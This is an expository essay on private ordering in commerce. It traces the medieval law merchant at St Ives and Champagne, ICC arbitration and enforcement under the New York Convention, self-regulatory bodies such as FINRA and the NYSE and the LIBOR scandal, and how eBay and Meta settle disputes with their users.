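The abbot of Ramsey, who held the fair under a royal grant of 1110, controlled enforcement. He appointed the court's officers and collected its fines. His men seized the goods of absent defendants and jailed others. In 1287, when Totte Simon tried to collect a tax on wool without the bailiffs' permission, the court summoned him and officials seized his goods.

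Merchants had most influence over judgment, since they helped decide cases. Sachs points out that unfree tenants also helped decide cases in ordinary manorial courts, and that nobody supposes those tenants governed themselves.

A case from 1293 gives some idea of the rules. William Martin owed £11 to John of Abingdon, a London cloth merchant, and another man sued Martin on John's behalf. Martin first argued that the man had no right to represent John. Two days later he produced a document in which John supposedly confirmed receiving the money. The plaintiff called it a forgery and asked for a jury, but Martin replied that nobody could challenge another person's deed. The court agreed, released Martin and fined the plaintiff.

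Sachs is fairly sure that the document was false, because John lived sixty miles away and Martin would have produced a genuine one at the first hearing. If he is right, Martin must have known the court's rules well enough to risk a forgery. That would show that the rules were predictable, but not that merchants had made them. Sachs argues that when the court did refer to "law merchant", it meant a mixture of local custom and common ideas of fair dealing. He found nothing in the rolls to suggest that the parties thought they shared a legal tradition with traders elsewhere.

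The records of one English court cannot establish what happened across Europe. But St Ives was among the largest fairs in England and drew merchants from as far as Italy, so its court records ought to contain some evidence of a universal merchant law if one existed.

### Three claims in one

Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, separates three claims that writers usually combine: that merchant law was universal, that it was independent of other legal orders, and that it came from custom. Some writers make these claims strongly, while others say only that the law was "largely" customary and "essentially" the same everywhere.

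The claim that merchant law was universal has the least support. Sachs found clear differences between the customs of English fairs and towns. Dyble reports that the term *lex mercatoria* appears in medieval England but not on the Continent, and that English sources use it almost entirely for special court procedures. The idea that it was a body of commercial rules took hold in the seventeenth century. Lawyers trained in Roman law were then defending the Admiralty court's jurisdiction against common lawyers, and arguing that merchants had their own international law helped their case.

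In her 2015 article *The Medieval Law Merchant*, the legal historian Emily Kadens adds that merchants had little need for such a law. They already had a well-developed trading infrastructure and local governments that protected their legal rights. Merchants could write the terms they wanted into a contract, and a foreigner who did not know a town's customs could hire a local broker who did. Custom is also hard to apply elsewhere, because people often define it only when a dispute arises, in terms that suit the place where the dispute arose.

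The milder version is easier to defend. Merchants in different towns faced similar problems, and Sachs accepts that they may have shared some broad principles, though he thinks towns arrived at similar rules separately. Dyble objects that defenders treat a long process, in which trading practice gradually supplied new legal ideas, as evidence that a complete body of law existed at a particular time. Merchants may well have influenced commercial law a great deal without having a separate legal system.

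The claim that merchant law was independent of rulers does not hold for either Champagne or St Ives. Its most determined defender, the economist Peter Leeson, answers three common objections in *One More Time With Feeling*. Critics say that international trade was too small until recently for the medieval law merchant to matter, that state courts have always backed private judges, and that the *lex mercatoria* is a myth that plays little or no part in settling modern trade disputes. Leeson holds that the evidence contradicts all three.

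Leeson has a good case on size, because an institution can work well even if the trade it serves is small. The second objection is much harder to answer for the Middle Ages, because many merchants at Champagne used public courts and appealed to higher ones. Leeson's side can fairly reply that those courts had little reach abroad, since London and Florence refused requests from the wardens. Private pressure probably mattered most abroad. The third objection is about today's arbitrators and their disputed "new *lex mercatoria*", so answering it would not show that the medieval version existed.

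The claim about custom rests partly on a misreading. Many writers, including Sachs, trace the claim to Levin Goldschmidt, a nineteenth-century German jurist who wrote that medieval merchants had created law out of their own needs. Dyble shows that Goldschmidt gave Roman law a large role and thought that merchants pursued their interests chiefly through the statutes of the city-states they dominated. On this view, merchants made commercial law by controlling a government, which let them write useful rules as well as rules against competitors, such as guild monopolies.

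### Was merchant justice faster?

Merchants wanted quick decisions, and some medieval courts offered them. A late thirteenth-century document describes the wardens' court at Champagne as sitting three times a day and allowing adjournments of only one day. If a creditor presented an unpaid bond, officials could arrest the debtor at once and sell his goods. The priory of St Ayoul, which had its own court for the first week of the autumn fair at Provins, was known for fast judgments and low fees, and its judges worked until midnight on the last day. At St Ives, William Martin's case resumed after two days.

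These are mostly descriptions of what courts promised, and there are no figures for how long cases usually took. Edwards and Ogilvie also found reasons to doubt that cases moved quickly. Appeals could go as far as the pope or the royal court in Paris, and bans on foreign debtors sometimes took years. When the wardens and French merchants proposed reforms to revive the fairs between 1315 and 1322, they first asked for shorter and earlier hearings.

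Quick procedure is the best-supported part of the story, at least for disputes between people who were still at the fair. But public courts provided it, so merchants did not need private courts to get it. Several of those public courts had a financial reason to be quick. Court fees were the only regular income of the self-governing towns of Champagne, and a merchant who disliked the mayor's court could often take his case to the count's.

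## Can commercial arbitration work without state courts?

Medieval merchants at the fairs mostly used public courts, while firms that trade across borders today often hire arbitrators. But an arbitrator's decision alone does not force the loser to pay. Following one dispute from the contract to the payment gives a good idea of how much arbitrators still need public courts.

### From contract to payment

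Suppose a Spanish company sells bottling machines to a Vietnamese brewery. The brewery complains that the machines run too slowly and withholds $5 million. That was the median amount in dispute in new cases in 2025 at the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation based in Paris. Its International Court of Arbitration administers cases, but arbitrators decide them.

The contract sends disputes to three arbitrators under the ICC's rules. It names English law as the governing law and Singapore as the seat, which is the arbitration's legal home. Hearings can take place elsewhere, but Singapore's courts supervise the arbitration and can annul the award. Neither company wanted to appear in the other's courts, so they picked a third country. The *2025 International Arbitration Survey*, by White & Case and Queen Mary University of London, found that London, Singapore and Hong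 Kong are the most popular seats. It collected 2,402 responses, largely from people who work in arbitration. Interviewees wanted a seat with a neutral legal system, courts that support arbitration and a strong record of enforcement.

The brewery might ignore the clause and sue in Vietnam. Under the New York Convention of 1958, a United Nations treaty, a Vietnamese court must send the parties to arbitration unless it finds the clause void or unworkable.

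Each company nominates an arbitrator, and those two nominate the president. If the brewery refuses to take part, the ICC appoints an arbitrator on its behalf, so the brewery cannot block the case by staying away. In 2025, parties nominated 58% of arbitrators, fellow arbitrators nominated 15%, and the ICC appointed the rest (ICC, 2026). Either side can challenge an arbitrator for bias, but the ICC accepted only two of the 38 challenges it received that year.

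If the Spanish company fears that the brewery will hide its money, it can ask for an emergency arbitrator, who rules within 15 days. Of the 25 emergency orders in 2025, ten granted at least part of the request. But an arbitrator has no power over the brewery's bank, because the bank never agreed to arbitrate, so freezing an account usually takes a court order. The Federal Judicial Center, the US federal courts' research and education agency, has a guide for American judges that covers the motions parties file in court before, during and after an arbitration.

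The two sides exchange written arguments and documents, and the arbitrators hold a hearing and draft an award. The ICC then reviews the draft. It can correct the form and point out problems of substance, but the arbitrators still make the decision. In 2025 the ICC approved 607 drafts and sent 67 back for more work.

Suppose the arbitrators order the brewery to pay the full $5 million and it refuses. The arbitrators have finished their work and have no bailiffs to collect the money. The Spanish company finds that the brewery has money in a Rotterdam bank, so it takes the award and the arbitration clause to a Dutch court. The court does not retry the case. Unless the brewery can show one of the serious defects the Convention lists, the court gives permission to enforce the award, and a bailiff seizes the money.

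### When a court may refuse

This last step works in most of the world. UNCITRAL (2026), the UN's trade law commission, lists 172 parties to the Convention, up from 146 in 2011. Yemen, Somalia, Libya and North Korea are among the few states that have not joined. Members may apply the Convention only to awards made in other member states, which is one reason to choose a seat such as Singapore.

A party that resists enforcement must prove one of five things:

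- The arbitration agreement was invalid, or a party lacked the legal capacity to make it.
- The losing party did not receive proper notice or could not present its case.
- The award decides matters that the parties had not submitted to arbitration.
- The choice of arbitrators or the procedure departed from what the parties had agreed.
- The award is not yet binding, or a court at the seat has annulled or suspended it.

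The court can also refuse on its own initiative if its law does not allow arbitration of that kind of dispute, or if enforcement would violate its public policy.

The list does not include errors of law or fact. If the arbitrators misread the contract and wrongly held the brewery liable, the Dutch court would still enforce the award. Born (2024), who calls the Convention a "global constitutional charter" for arbitration, also accuses some courts of misapplying the ground about procedure. The treaty largely leaves the practical steps of enforcement to each state, so these differ too. A handbook for judges from the International Council for Commercial Arbitration (ICCA) quotes a 2008 UN report that found "diverging solutions" among members.

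### Do arbitrators apply a law of their own?

In the 1960s a few European scholars, including the French jurist Berthold Goldman, argued that international trade had again produced its own law. This "new *lex mercatoria*" supposedly consists of trade customs, standard contracts and principles common to most legal systems. A judge in Madrid has to start from Spanish law, including its rules on when foreign law applies, but an arbitrator, on this view, serves no state and can apply the merchants' law directly. Most arbitration statutes now let parties choose rules that no state has enacted.

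The thesis depends partly on where an arbitrator's power comes from. *International Arbitration as a transnational System of Justice*, a 2012 essay by the arbitration lawyer Emmanuel Gaillard, distinguishes three answers. In the most traditional view, the power comes only from the law of the arbitration's seat. In another, it comes from every state willing to enforce the award. In the third, it comes from a legal order that states have created through their shared acceptance of arbitration and that is separate from any one of them.

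The choice matters when a court at the seat annuls an award. In one case an Indonesian firm sold pepper to a French buyer, and the cargo sank. Arbitrators in London decided for the buyer, the English High Court overturned part of their award, and the arbitrators then decided for the seller. In 2007 France's highest civil court nevertheless let the buyer enforce the original award, reasoning that an international award belongs to no state's legal order. This is about as far as any court has gone towards the third view, but the buyer still needed a French court to enforce the award. In the survey, 61% disagreed with the French approach, saying that an award annulled at the seat should not be enforceable elsewhere.

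The new *lex mercatoria* is a poor description of what merchants want. The ICC found that the contract specified the governing law in 95% of its new cases in 2025. Only 1.7% of contracts, or about 15, referred to anything other than national law, and that figure includes references to the UN sales convention, a treaty that states wrote.

The figures do not entirely rule out the thesis. They cover contracts and not awards, so they would not show when an arbitrator relied on trade custom to interpret a contract under English law. Arbitrators also sometimes apply international principles that neither party mentioned. These points suggest that custom supplements national law, but give little reason to think that it replaces it.

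Firms seem to want a state's law without that state's courts. English law governed 113 of the new ICC cases, but only 57 of the parties were from the United Kingdom, so at least 56 of those cases had no British party.

### Is it fast?

ICC cases that ended with a final award in 2025 took 27 months on average, with a median of 23. In 2024, the average was 26 months and the median 22, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2025). These figures include any time for which the parties agreed to suspend the case. The 2025 figures exclude the 346 cases that parties withdrew that year, more than half of them before any arbitrators were in place.

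An ICC arbitration lasting 23 months takes about half as long as the World Bank estimates for a lawsuit over a faulty delivery in India, but more than four times as long as it estimates for one in Singapore. The comparison is rough because the Bank's hypothetical dispute was much smaller and simpler than most ICC cases.

Some of the delay comes from the arbitrators. The ICC expects three-member panels to submit a draft award within three months of the last hearing or written argument, and sole arbitrators within two. In 2025 only 51% of draft final awards under the ordinary procedure met the deadline, and 38 were more than three months late. The survey's respondents blamed lawyers more. Asked which behaviour did most to slow cases down, 46% chose either needlessly combative lawyers or excessively long submissions, and 39% chose passive or late arbitrators.

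White & Case and Queen Mary University of London note that users consistently rank time and cost among arbitration's main drawbacks. Even so, 87% of respondents to their survey preferred arbitration for cross-border disputes, either alone or combined with methods such as mediation. Interviewees mentioned speed, flexibility and expertise among its advantages, but put the ability to enforce awards around the world first. Most respondents make their living from arbitration, so the 87% deserves some scepticism, but it is harder to see why they would exaggerate how slow it is.

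Arbitral institutions have responded with faster tracks. The ICC's expedited procedure normally uses one arbitrator, who should issue the award within six months of the first planning conference. Of the 130 final awards under this procedure in 2025, 65% came at or close to the deadline, and 37 were more than a month late. Daily Jus' *Where the arbitration market is heading* (2026) reports that almost one in five ICC cases used the procedure in 2025, and that one in eight cases at the Singapore International Arbitration Centre used its fast tracks.

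In the survey, 84% of people who had used expedited procedures found them more efficient than ordinary arbitration, but few parties ask for them. Of the ICC's 169 expedited cases in 2025, 158 were expedited automatically because the claim was small enough, usually no more than $3 million. The parties chose the procedure in the other 11. The ICC regards such requests as a sign of trust, but they account for only 138 of its 1,034 expedited cases since 2017. Lower cost (65%) was a more common reason than a quick result (58%) for choosing a fast track, although in-house lawyers in private companies thought speed mattered just as much as cost.

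Faster arbitration can also leave the winner with an award that courts will not enforce. In 2017 a Shanghai court refused to enforce an award from the Singapore centre because the contract called for three arbitrators and the centre had appointed only one, under its expedited procedure. The ICC's rules also allow a sole arbitrator whatever the contract says.

### Expulsion instead of seizure

Drahozal treats trade tribunals, such as those for diamonds and cotton, as the standard example of private ordering. They rely on the threat of expulsion to enforce their awards. In the brewery's case only the judges are private, since the rules are English and a Dutch bailiff enforces the award.

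Expulsion works on people who need to keep trading with the group. Many parties to ICC arbitration belong to no such group. Construction and engineering accounted for 28% of the new cases in 2025, and the parties came from 147 countries and territories. A contractor that builds one power station abroad may never work for that client again, and they share no association that could exclude either of them. A court can seize the loser's assets even if the parties will never deal with each other again, provided those assets are within its reach.

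Some trades combine their own sanctions with enforcement by state courts. The Grain and Feed Trade Association in London can circulate the name of a firm that ignores an award, and the winner can also ask a state court to enforce the award under the New York Convention. Shipping and commodity arbitrators also work quickly with little help from the state, often deciding on documents alone. Interviewees attributed this to the arbitrators' specialist knowledge of the trade.

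### Why do losers pay?

Most losing parties pay without being forced to. Arbitration lawyers have long put the figure at around 90%. The results of the 2025 survey are less encouraging. Asked about private companies and individuals who lost, 40% of respondents said that they "often" or "almost always" paid voluntarily, 44% said "sometimes", and 16% said "rarely" or "never". These are shares of respondents, not of awards, so they do not directly contradict the 90% figure. Some interviewees also admitted to answering from general impressions, which one bad experience can distort. White & Case and Queen Mary University of London therefore think the real rate may be higher.

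Many losing parties pay without having their assets seized, which seems to support Leeson's argument in *One More Time With Feeling* that private judges don't always depend on state courts. They may pay to keep a customer, or because, as one interviewee put it, both sides want "a quick resolution".

But a credible threat of seizure would also make losing parties pay before anything is seized. Suppose the Spanish company has an 80% chance of seizing the brewery's $5 million. Resisting would cost the brewery $600,000, and enforcement would cost the company $400,000. The brewery then expects to lose $4.6 million by fighting and the company expects to gain $3.6 million, so both do better with any settlement in between. If the brewery hides its assets well enough to cut the chance to 30%, the settlement range falls to between $1.1 million and $2.1 million. In both cases the brewery pays "voluntarily",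 but the amount depends almost entirely on what state courts could do.

Foreign courts often grant states immunity, which makes their assets harder to seize, and states pay less readily than private debtors. In ordinary arbitration, 25% of respondents said that states and state-owned bodies rarely or never paid voluntarily, while 16% said so of private debtors. This is slight evidence that debtors pay because they fear seizure, though governments may also refuse for political reasons that companies do not have.

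Other figures in the survey, however, suggest that legal force has little effect on payment. Investors can bring claims against states at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, part of the World Bank Group. A separate treaty covers its awards and does not let national courts refuse to enforce them on the New York Convention's grounds. If legal force were what mattered, states should pay these awards more often, but respondents reported almost the same rate of payment as in ordinary arbitration. Immunity protects state property under both systems, though, so the stronger treaty may not make seizure much more likely.

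## What happens when financial markets police themselves?

A stockbroker always needs access to the market, whereas the loser of an arbitration may never need to deal with the other side again. Whoever controls that access can therefore punish brokers without court officers to enforce the penalty. Self-regulatory organizations (SROs) rely on this power. They are industry bodies that write and enforce rules for their own members, often under a state regulator. The largest in the United States is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit company that oversees stockbroking firms.

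### How an SRO works

Almost every American firm that buys and sells securities for the public must join FINRA, and its brokers must register and pass exams. According to *FINRA's Sky Isn't Falling (Just Yet)*, an overview by the law firm Carlton Fields, FINRA also writes and enforces rules of conduct, monitors firms, and refers fraud investigations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator. Its inspectors can demand documents and testimony, and anyone who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry.

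*Frank Black v. SEC* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina, describes FINRA's disciplinary process. FINRA must bring specific charges, and a panel of three hears them. The loser can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. An appeal within FINRA normally suspends the penalty, but an appeal to the SEC does not.

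Many firms settle with FINRA. In a case from April, J.P. Morgan Securities accepted a censure and a $3.25 million fine without admitting or denying the findings (FINRA, *Disciplinary Actions June 2026*, 2026). FINRA can also expel firms, and in June 2026 it expelled one in New York over claims that the founders had traded excessively in customers' accounts, which earned the firm millions (Perera, *FINRA Expels NY Firm, Bars Founders Over Churning Scheme*, 2026).

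FINRA makes rules, decides cases and enforces its decisions, but the state is involved in all three. The SEC approves the rules and reviews the decisions, and under federal law a firm that FINRA expels can no longer deal with the public. When the New York Diamond Dealers Club expelled Martin Rapaport, by contrast, other dealers could still choose to trade with him.

### Expertise and leniency

Supporters of self-regulation argue that people who work in a market understand its abuses better than civil servants do. The industry, rather than taxpayers, pays for the inspectors. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) can also change a rule without waiting for a legislature, and it can punish conduct that is unethical but legal, because members promise to follow "just and equitable principles of trade".

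Because an SRO is private, it is also free from some limits on government. In 2002 a federal appeals court let FINRA's predecessor demand interviews with brokers whom prosecutors were also investigating. The brokers claimed the constitutional right against self-incrimination, but the court held that this right did not protect them from a private body.

The main objection is that members have reasons to go easy on one another. Suppose a large firm pays an exchange $5 million a year in fees and overcharges its customers by $20 million a year. Expelling the firm would save the customers $20 million, but customers are not members and have no vote. If the remaining members would gain only $3 million from the exchange's better reputation, they do better by keeping the firm and its fees.

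Members have a similar reason to keep quiet about fraud. Publishing a case warns customers and deters other cheats, but it also makes people doubt the rest of the market. The Diamond Dealers Club's posted photographs were useful to members because the members themselves extended credit, whereas on a stock exchange the people who most need the warning are usually outsiders.

### New York: from club to supervised body

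In 1792, 24 New York brokers agreed to favour one another in their dealings and to charge customers a commission of at least a quarter of one percent. The New York Stock Exchange traces its origins to this agreement. The exchange became a private club with a fixed number of seats, which members bought and sold. It settled disputes between members and could suspend or expel them, and courts mostly left it alone. Some of its rules protected customers, but others protected members' incomes, including the fixed minimum commissions that lasted until 1975.

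American share prices began to collapse in October 1929, and by July 1932 they were 89% below their peak. Senate hearings then publicised "pools", groups of traders who bought a stock together, hoping to sell it at a higher price. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and required exchanges to register with it, but let them keep their power to discipline members. William O. Douglas, who became the SEC's chairman in 1937, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door.

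The case that self-regulation caused the crash is weak, although the Senate hearings gave Congress good reason to distrust the Exchange. Speculators had borrowed heavily to buy shares, and the banking failures that followed had little to do with the Exchange's rules. The law professor Paul Mahoney later examined trading by the pools that the Senate had identified and found little evidence of manipulation. The Exchange had also required listed companies to publish accounts when federal law did not.

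The Exchange's handling of Richard Whitney, its president from 1930 to 1935, is better evidence of leniency. Whitney had fought federal regulation while stealing from clients. In late 1937 the trustees of a fund for members' families found that he had kept bonds belonging to it. He borrowed money from his brother, a partner at J.P. Morgan, to return them. Neither the brother nor the trustees alerted the SEC. But the Exchange's own auditors exposed him a few months later, and he went to prison. The scandal helped Douglas push the Exchange to replace its unpaid president with a salaried one.

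Many securities traded "over the counter", directly between dealers and outside any exchange. The Maloney Act of 1938 let these dealers form associations that could discipline their members under SEC oversight. The only general association to register was the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), in 1939. Membership was voluntary in principle, but members could refuse to give non-members the discounts that dealers gave one another. Congress gave the SEC much more control over the rules of self-regulatory organizations in 1975 and made membership compulsory in 1983.

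The NASD also ran Nasdaq, an electronic stock market, and so policed its own customers. Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks almost never used odd eighths, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. With a gap of 12.5 cents, an investor who bought and sold 1,000 shares would have saved $125. In this case, the SRO's conflict of interest contributed directly to its failure to police the dealers. The SEC censured the NASD for that failure in 1996, and the NASD agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years.

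FINRA was formed in July 2007, when the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. The merger was meant largely to spare firms that belonged to both from two rulebooks and two sets of inspectors, not to respond to a crisis. The Exchange had also become a shareholder-owned company the year before, which made it more awkward for it to regulate its own customers.

In 2008 Bernard Madoff, a former Nasdaq chairman, confessed to an enormous fraud. The NASD and its successor, FINRA, had inspected his brokerage for years without finding it. The SEC also missed it, despite receiving six substantial complaints about him since 1992, so the case is weak evidence about whether private or public inspectors do better.

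### London: from club to state regulator

The London Stock Exchange was also a members' club with fixed commissions, and the Bank of England informally oversaw the City, London's financial district. By the early 1980s the competition authorities were challenging the commissions in court, and several investment firms had collapsed. The government settled the case on the condition that the exchange abolish fixed commissions, which it did in October 1986. The government also asked the law professor Jim Gower to review investor protection.

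The Financial Services Act 1986, which followed Jim Gower's review of investor protection, gave self-regulation a legal basis in Britain. Running an investment business without authorisation became a crime, and most firms obtained authorisation by joining one of five self-regulating organisations (SROs), each covering part of the industry. The Act also placed the SROs under the Securities and Investments Board, a private company funded by the industry that exercised legal powers delegated by ministers.

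The new system soon ran into scandals. After the newspaper owner Robert Maxwell died in 1991, investigators found that he had taken more than £400 million from his companies' pension funds. The SRO for fund managers had authorised the firms that managed the money and later admitted failings in its supervision. From 1988, salespeople also persuaded many people to leave good workplace pension schemes for worse personal ones. Compensating them eventually cost the industry more than £11 billion.

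In May 1997 the new Labour government announced that a single regulator would replace the whole arrangement. This regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), gained its full powers in 2001. Of all the British and American reforms, this one came closest to ending self-regulation, though the FSA was legally a company funded by fees from the firms it regulated.

Self-regulation was only partly to blame for the scandals. The SROs were slow to stop bad pension sales, but the government had encouraged people to take out personal pensions, and there was little law on employers' schemes. The Bank of England, a public body, was the main supervisor of Barings, which a single trader bankrupted in 1995. The government took banking supervision away from the Bank as well. The FSA did no better in the next crisis. Its own auditors criticised its supervision of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that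 needed rescue in 2007, and Parliament replaced the FSA with two new regulators in 2013.

### LIBOR

The 1986 Act did not cover the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR), a set of interest rates on which loans and financial contracts around the world depended. A trade body, the British Bankers' Association, ran it. Each day, every bank on a panel stated what it would have to pay to borrow from other banks. The dollar panel long had 16 banks, and the dollar rate was the average of the middle eight figures.

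A single bank could still move the average. Suppose the 16 submissions run from 3.00% to 3.15% in steps of 0.01. The average of the middle eight is 3.075%. If the bank that should submit 3.04% submits 3.20% instead, its figure is dropped, but 3.12% moves into the middle eight and the average rises to 3.085%. On $10 billion of contracts, an extra 0.01 of a percentage point for three months comes to $250,000.

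Traders at several banks asked colleagues to adjust their submissions in this way. During the financial crisis some banks also understated their borrowing costs to avoid looking weak. Barclays agreed in June 2012 to pay British and American authorities about £290 million, and other banks later paid more.

LIBOR's private design was a large part of the problem. The banks that supplied the figures held contracts that depended on the result, and nobody independent checked them. But public officials knew of the danger, since the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the Bank of England discussed its weaknesses in 2008, and the bankers' association was still left to review its own rate.

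In 2012 an official review recommended supervising Libor rather than abolishing it. A state regulator began overseeing the banks' submissions in 2013, and a private exchange company took over administration of the rate in 2014. The deeper problem was that banks no longer lent to each other enough to give even honest submitters much evidence for their estimates. The last Libor rates based on panels of banks ended in 2023. Their main replacements in dollars and sterling come from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the Bank of England, which calculate them from actual loans. The state thus first supervised a private function and then largely took it over.

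### Is FINRA part of the government?

FINRA's opponents argue that it cannot have both the powers of a government and the freedoms of a private association. They say that if it is private, Congress has given it public power without enough control, and that if it is public, the Constitution requires properly appointed officials and, for some penalties, a jury. The Supreme Court strengthened the jury argument in 2024, when it held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that defendants have a right to a jury when the SEC seeks to fine them for fraud.

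So far the courts have treated FINRA as private, and FINRA's *Order Denying Respondent's Motion to Dismiss on Constitutional Grounds* (2026) explains why. A corporation counts as part of the government if a special law created it to serve public aims and the government permanently appoints most of its directors, and FINRA meets neither condition. Heavy regulation does not turn a private decision into an official one either, unless the state coerced or strongly encouraged it. The broker in that case objected that FINRA employees could not judge him neutrally. A FINRA employee rejected the objection, but relied on court rulings that working for a body that collects fines does not by itself make a judge biased.

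The longest fight concerns Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* gives the history. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' funds and ordered it to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. A year later FINRA accused the firm of violating the order over 35,000 times and began a fast-track expulsion. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine this way until the SEC reviewed the decision. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2025) shows that the Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal, and FINRA changed its rules to require the review.

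Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's remaining, broader claims in April 2026. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* quotes her view that the SEC keeps "plenary power" over FINRA's rules and their application. She also noted that the NASD had arisen "without any government intervention". That is true of its incorporation, but Congress had passed an act inviting such associations to form a year earlier.

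Other judges have shown more doubt. Eric Smith owned most of a company that controlled a FINRA member, but he never registered himself. FINRA barred him from the industry and ordered him to repay $130,000 to investors he had defrauded. In *Smith v. SEC*, a different federal appeals court held in 2026 that controlling a member firm brought him under FINRA's authority. It refused to decide whether he had a right to a jury because he had not first raised the issue with the SEC, but the majority said he "may well have been entitled" to one.

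Judge Eric Murphy went further in a separate opinion, which Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* summarises. Early brokers chose to join an exchange and accepted its tribunals in return. Since 1983 they have had to join or leave the business, so their consent may no longer justify the loss of a jury, though Murphy left that question open. His argument is the most serious challenge to calling FINRA a self-regulator in the old sense, because a rule that brokers must accept to stay in business looks much more like law than like a club's bylaws.

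*6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge* (Bantz, 2026) reported in July that the court would not reconsider Smith's case. *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026) reports that a penalised broker asked the Supreme Court in October to hear a challenge to FINRA's in-house fines. Two other brokerages sued in Delaware in April. They claim that one firm lost the company that processed its trades soon after FINRA published its accusations, before any hearing. If so, the damage to the firm's reputation harmed it sooner than FINRA's own procedure could have.

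The case of Frank Black, a North Carolina broker, gives some idea of how quick the procedure is. FINRA charged him in September 2015, barred him for life, fined him and his firm, and had finished its internal appeal by May 2019. He then appealed to the SEC, which took four and a half years to set aside the bar and halve the remaining fines. He remained barred during that appeal. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which opposes FINRA's powers, complains in *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA's Illegal 'Private' Enforcement Regime* (2026) that no court had considered the merits in ten years.

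More government review would not clearly have helped Black, since the government's part of the case took longer than FINRA's. Delaying penalties until the SEC has reviewed them could keep someone like Black from losing years of work to a decision that is later overturned, but it could also let a firm that is cheating its customers carry on until the SEC acts.

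## How do online platforms govern their users?

Online platforms such as eBay and Facebook are companies whose services other people use to trade, post or distribute software. A platform writes the terms of service, its staff and software decide who has broken them, and it carries out the penalties itself. People who sell on eBay or post on Facebook have no vote on the rules, whereas American stockbrokers' firms elect some of the board of FINRA, which regulates them.

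### Rules, judges and penalties in one company

Facebook once let its users vote on policy changes. In December 2012, about 88% of the 669,000 people who voted wanted to keep that right. But the result would bind the company only if 30% of all users voted, then about 300 million people, so Facebook abolished the votes.

Software makes many of the decisions about who has broken a rule, and human reviewers make others. A platform can then remove a post or listing, show it to fewer people, withhold a seller's money or close the account.

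None of these penalties requires a court, because the platform already controls what the user wants. In the bottling-machine dispute, the winner had to find the brewery's money in Rotterdam and ask a Dutch judge for it. eBay handles its sellers' payments, so it can refund a buyer and charge the seller. Facebook stores the posts it hides, and Apple controls which apps most iPhones can install. Diamond dealers had to persuade other traders to shun a cheat, but a platform can act alone. It can even punish a seller who never plans to return, if it still holds some of their money. For that reason, eBay may hold a new seller's payments for weeks.

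In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields platforms from most lawsuits over what they remove, so a banned user rarely has much recourse in court.

### A buyer's complaint on eBay

Suppose a jacket bought on eBay arrives torn. eBay's money-back guarantee gives the buyer 30 days from delivery to report this, and the seller has three business days to resolve the problem. If the seller doesn't, the buyer can ask eBay to decide the case. eBay looks at the photographs, messages and delivery records and usually decides within about two days. If the buyer wins, eBay pays the refund and recovers the money from the seller, who has 30 days to appeal.

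The dispute can end in little more than a week if the buyer does not have to return the jacket first. Even Singapore's courts would need months, but few people anywhere would sue over $80. Without eBay's process, the buyer would probably lose the money unless their card company stepped in. The cost of suing therefore explains the system better than court delays do.

Colin Rule, who ran eBay's dispute system until 2011, put its caseload at about 60 million disputes a year, with software settling around 90% of them without an employee. The figure is old and comes from the company's side, so it is only a rough guide. Public help for shoppers is tiny by comparison. The European Consumer Centre in Ireland (ECCI), which helps people who buy across borders, says it handled 4,182 queries and complaints in 2025 and recovered about €421,000. Businesses have often already refused to settle the cases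 it receives. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), ECCI also complains that automated customer service often makes it harder for consumers to resolve disputes themselves.

A marketplace can refund a buyer without removing the bad seller. It earns money from sellers, so it has a reason to be lenient with them, as a stock exchange does with a large member firm. The European Commission found that AliExpress, Alibaba's international marketplace, left illegal listings up for weeks after they were flagged. Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures* adds that sellers kept trading after AliExpress had penalised them, because it did not enforce its own policy. In November 2026 the Commission made a similar accusation against another marketplace, Temu. Rijo (2026), in *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%*, explains that Temu penalises a single store, so a trader who runs several can keep selling through the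 others. If the Commission is right, Temu, like an anonymous market, fails to keep out cheats who return under new names, even though it can close any store. Its failure also harms people with no account, such as a child given an unsafe toy.

### Meta and its Oversight Board

Most disputes on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, concern speech rather than money. Facebook gives users strikes for breaking its rules, and repeated strikes can lead to temporary suspensions and then a permanent ban. Instagram has no temporary suspensions. It may restrict livestreaming instead, but only accounts with at least 1,000 followers can livestream, according to Punto Informatico's *L'Oversight Board di Meta critica i ban e chiede più trasparenza*.

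One reviewer's mistake can lead to the removal of many users' posts. Meta keeps a bank of images that its reviewers have judged to break a rule, and software removes them wherever they reappear. In one case, a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, and the software then removed it no matter who posted it.

Users who have lost an appeal within Meta can turn to the Oversight Board, a panel of academics, journalists, former politicians and others that began work in 2020. Meta set it up and pays for it through a trust. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), it received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. In 31 of those cases, Meta reversed its original decision after the Board selected the case but before it ruled. Like a supreme court, the Board picks cases that raise wider questions and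 declines nearly all appeals.

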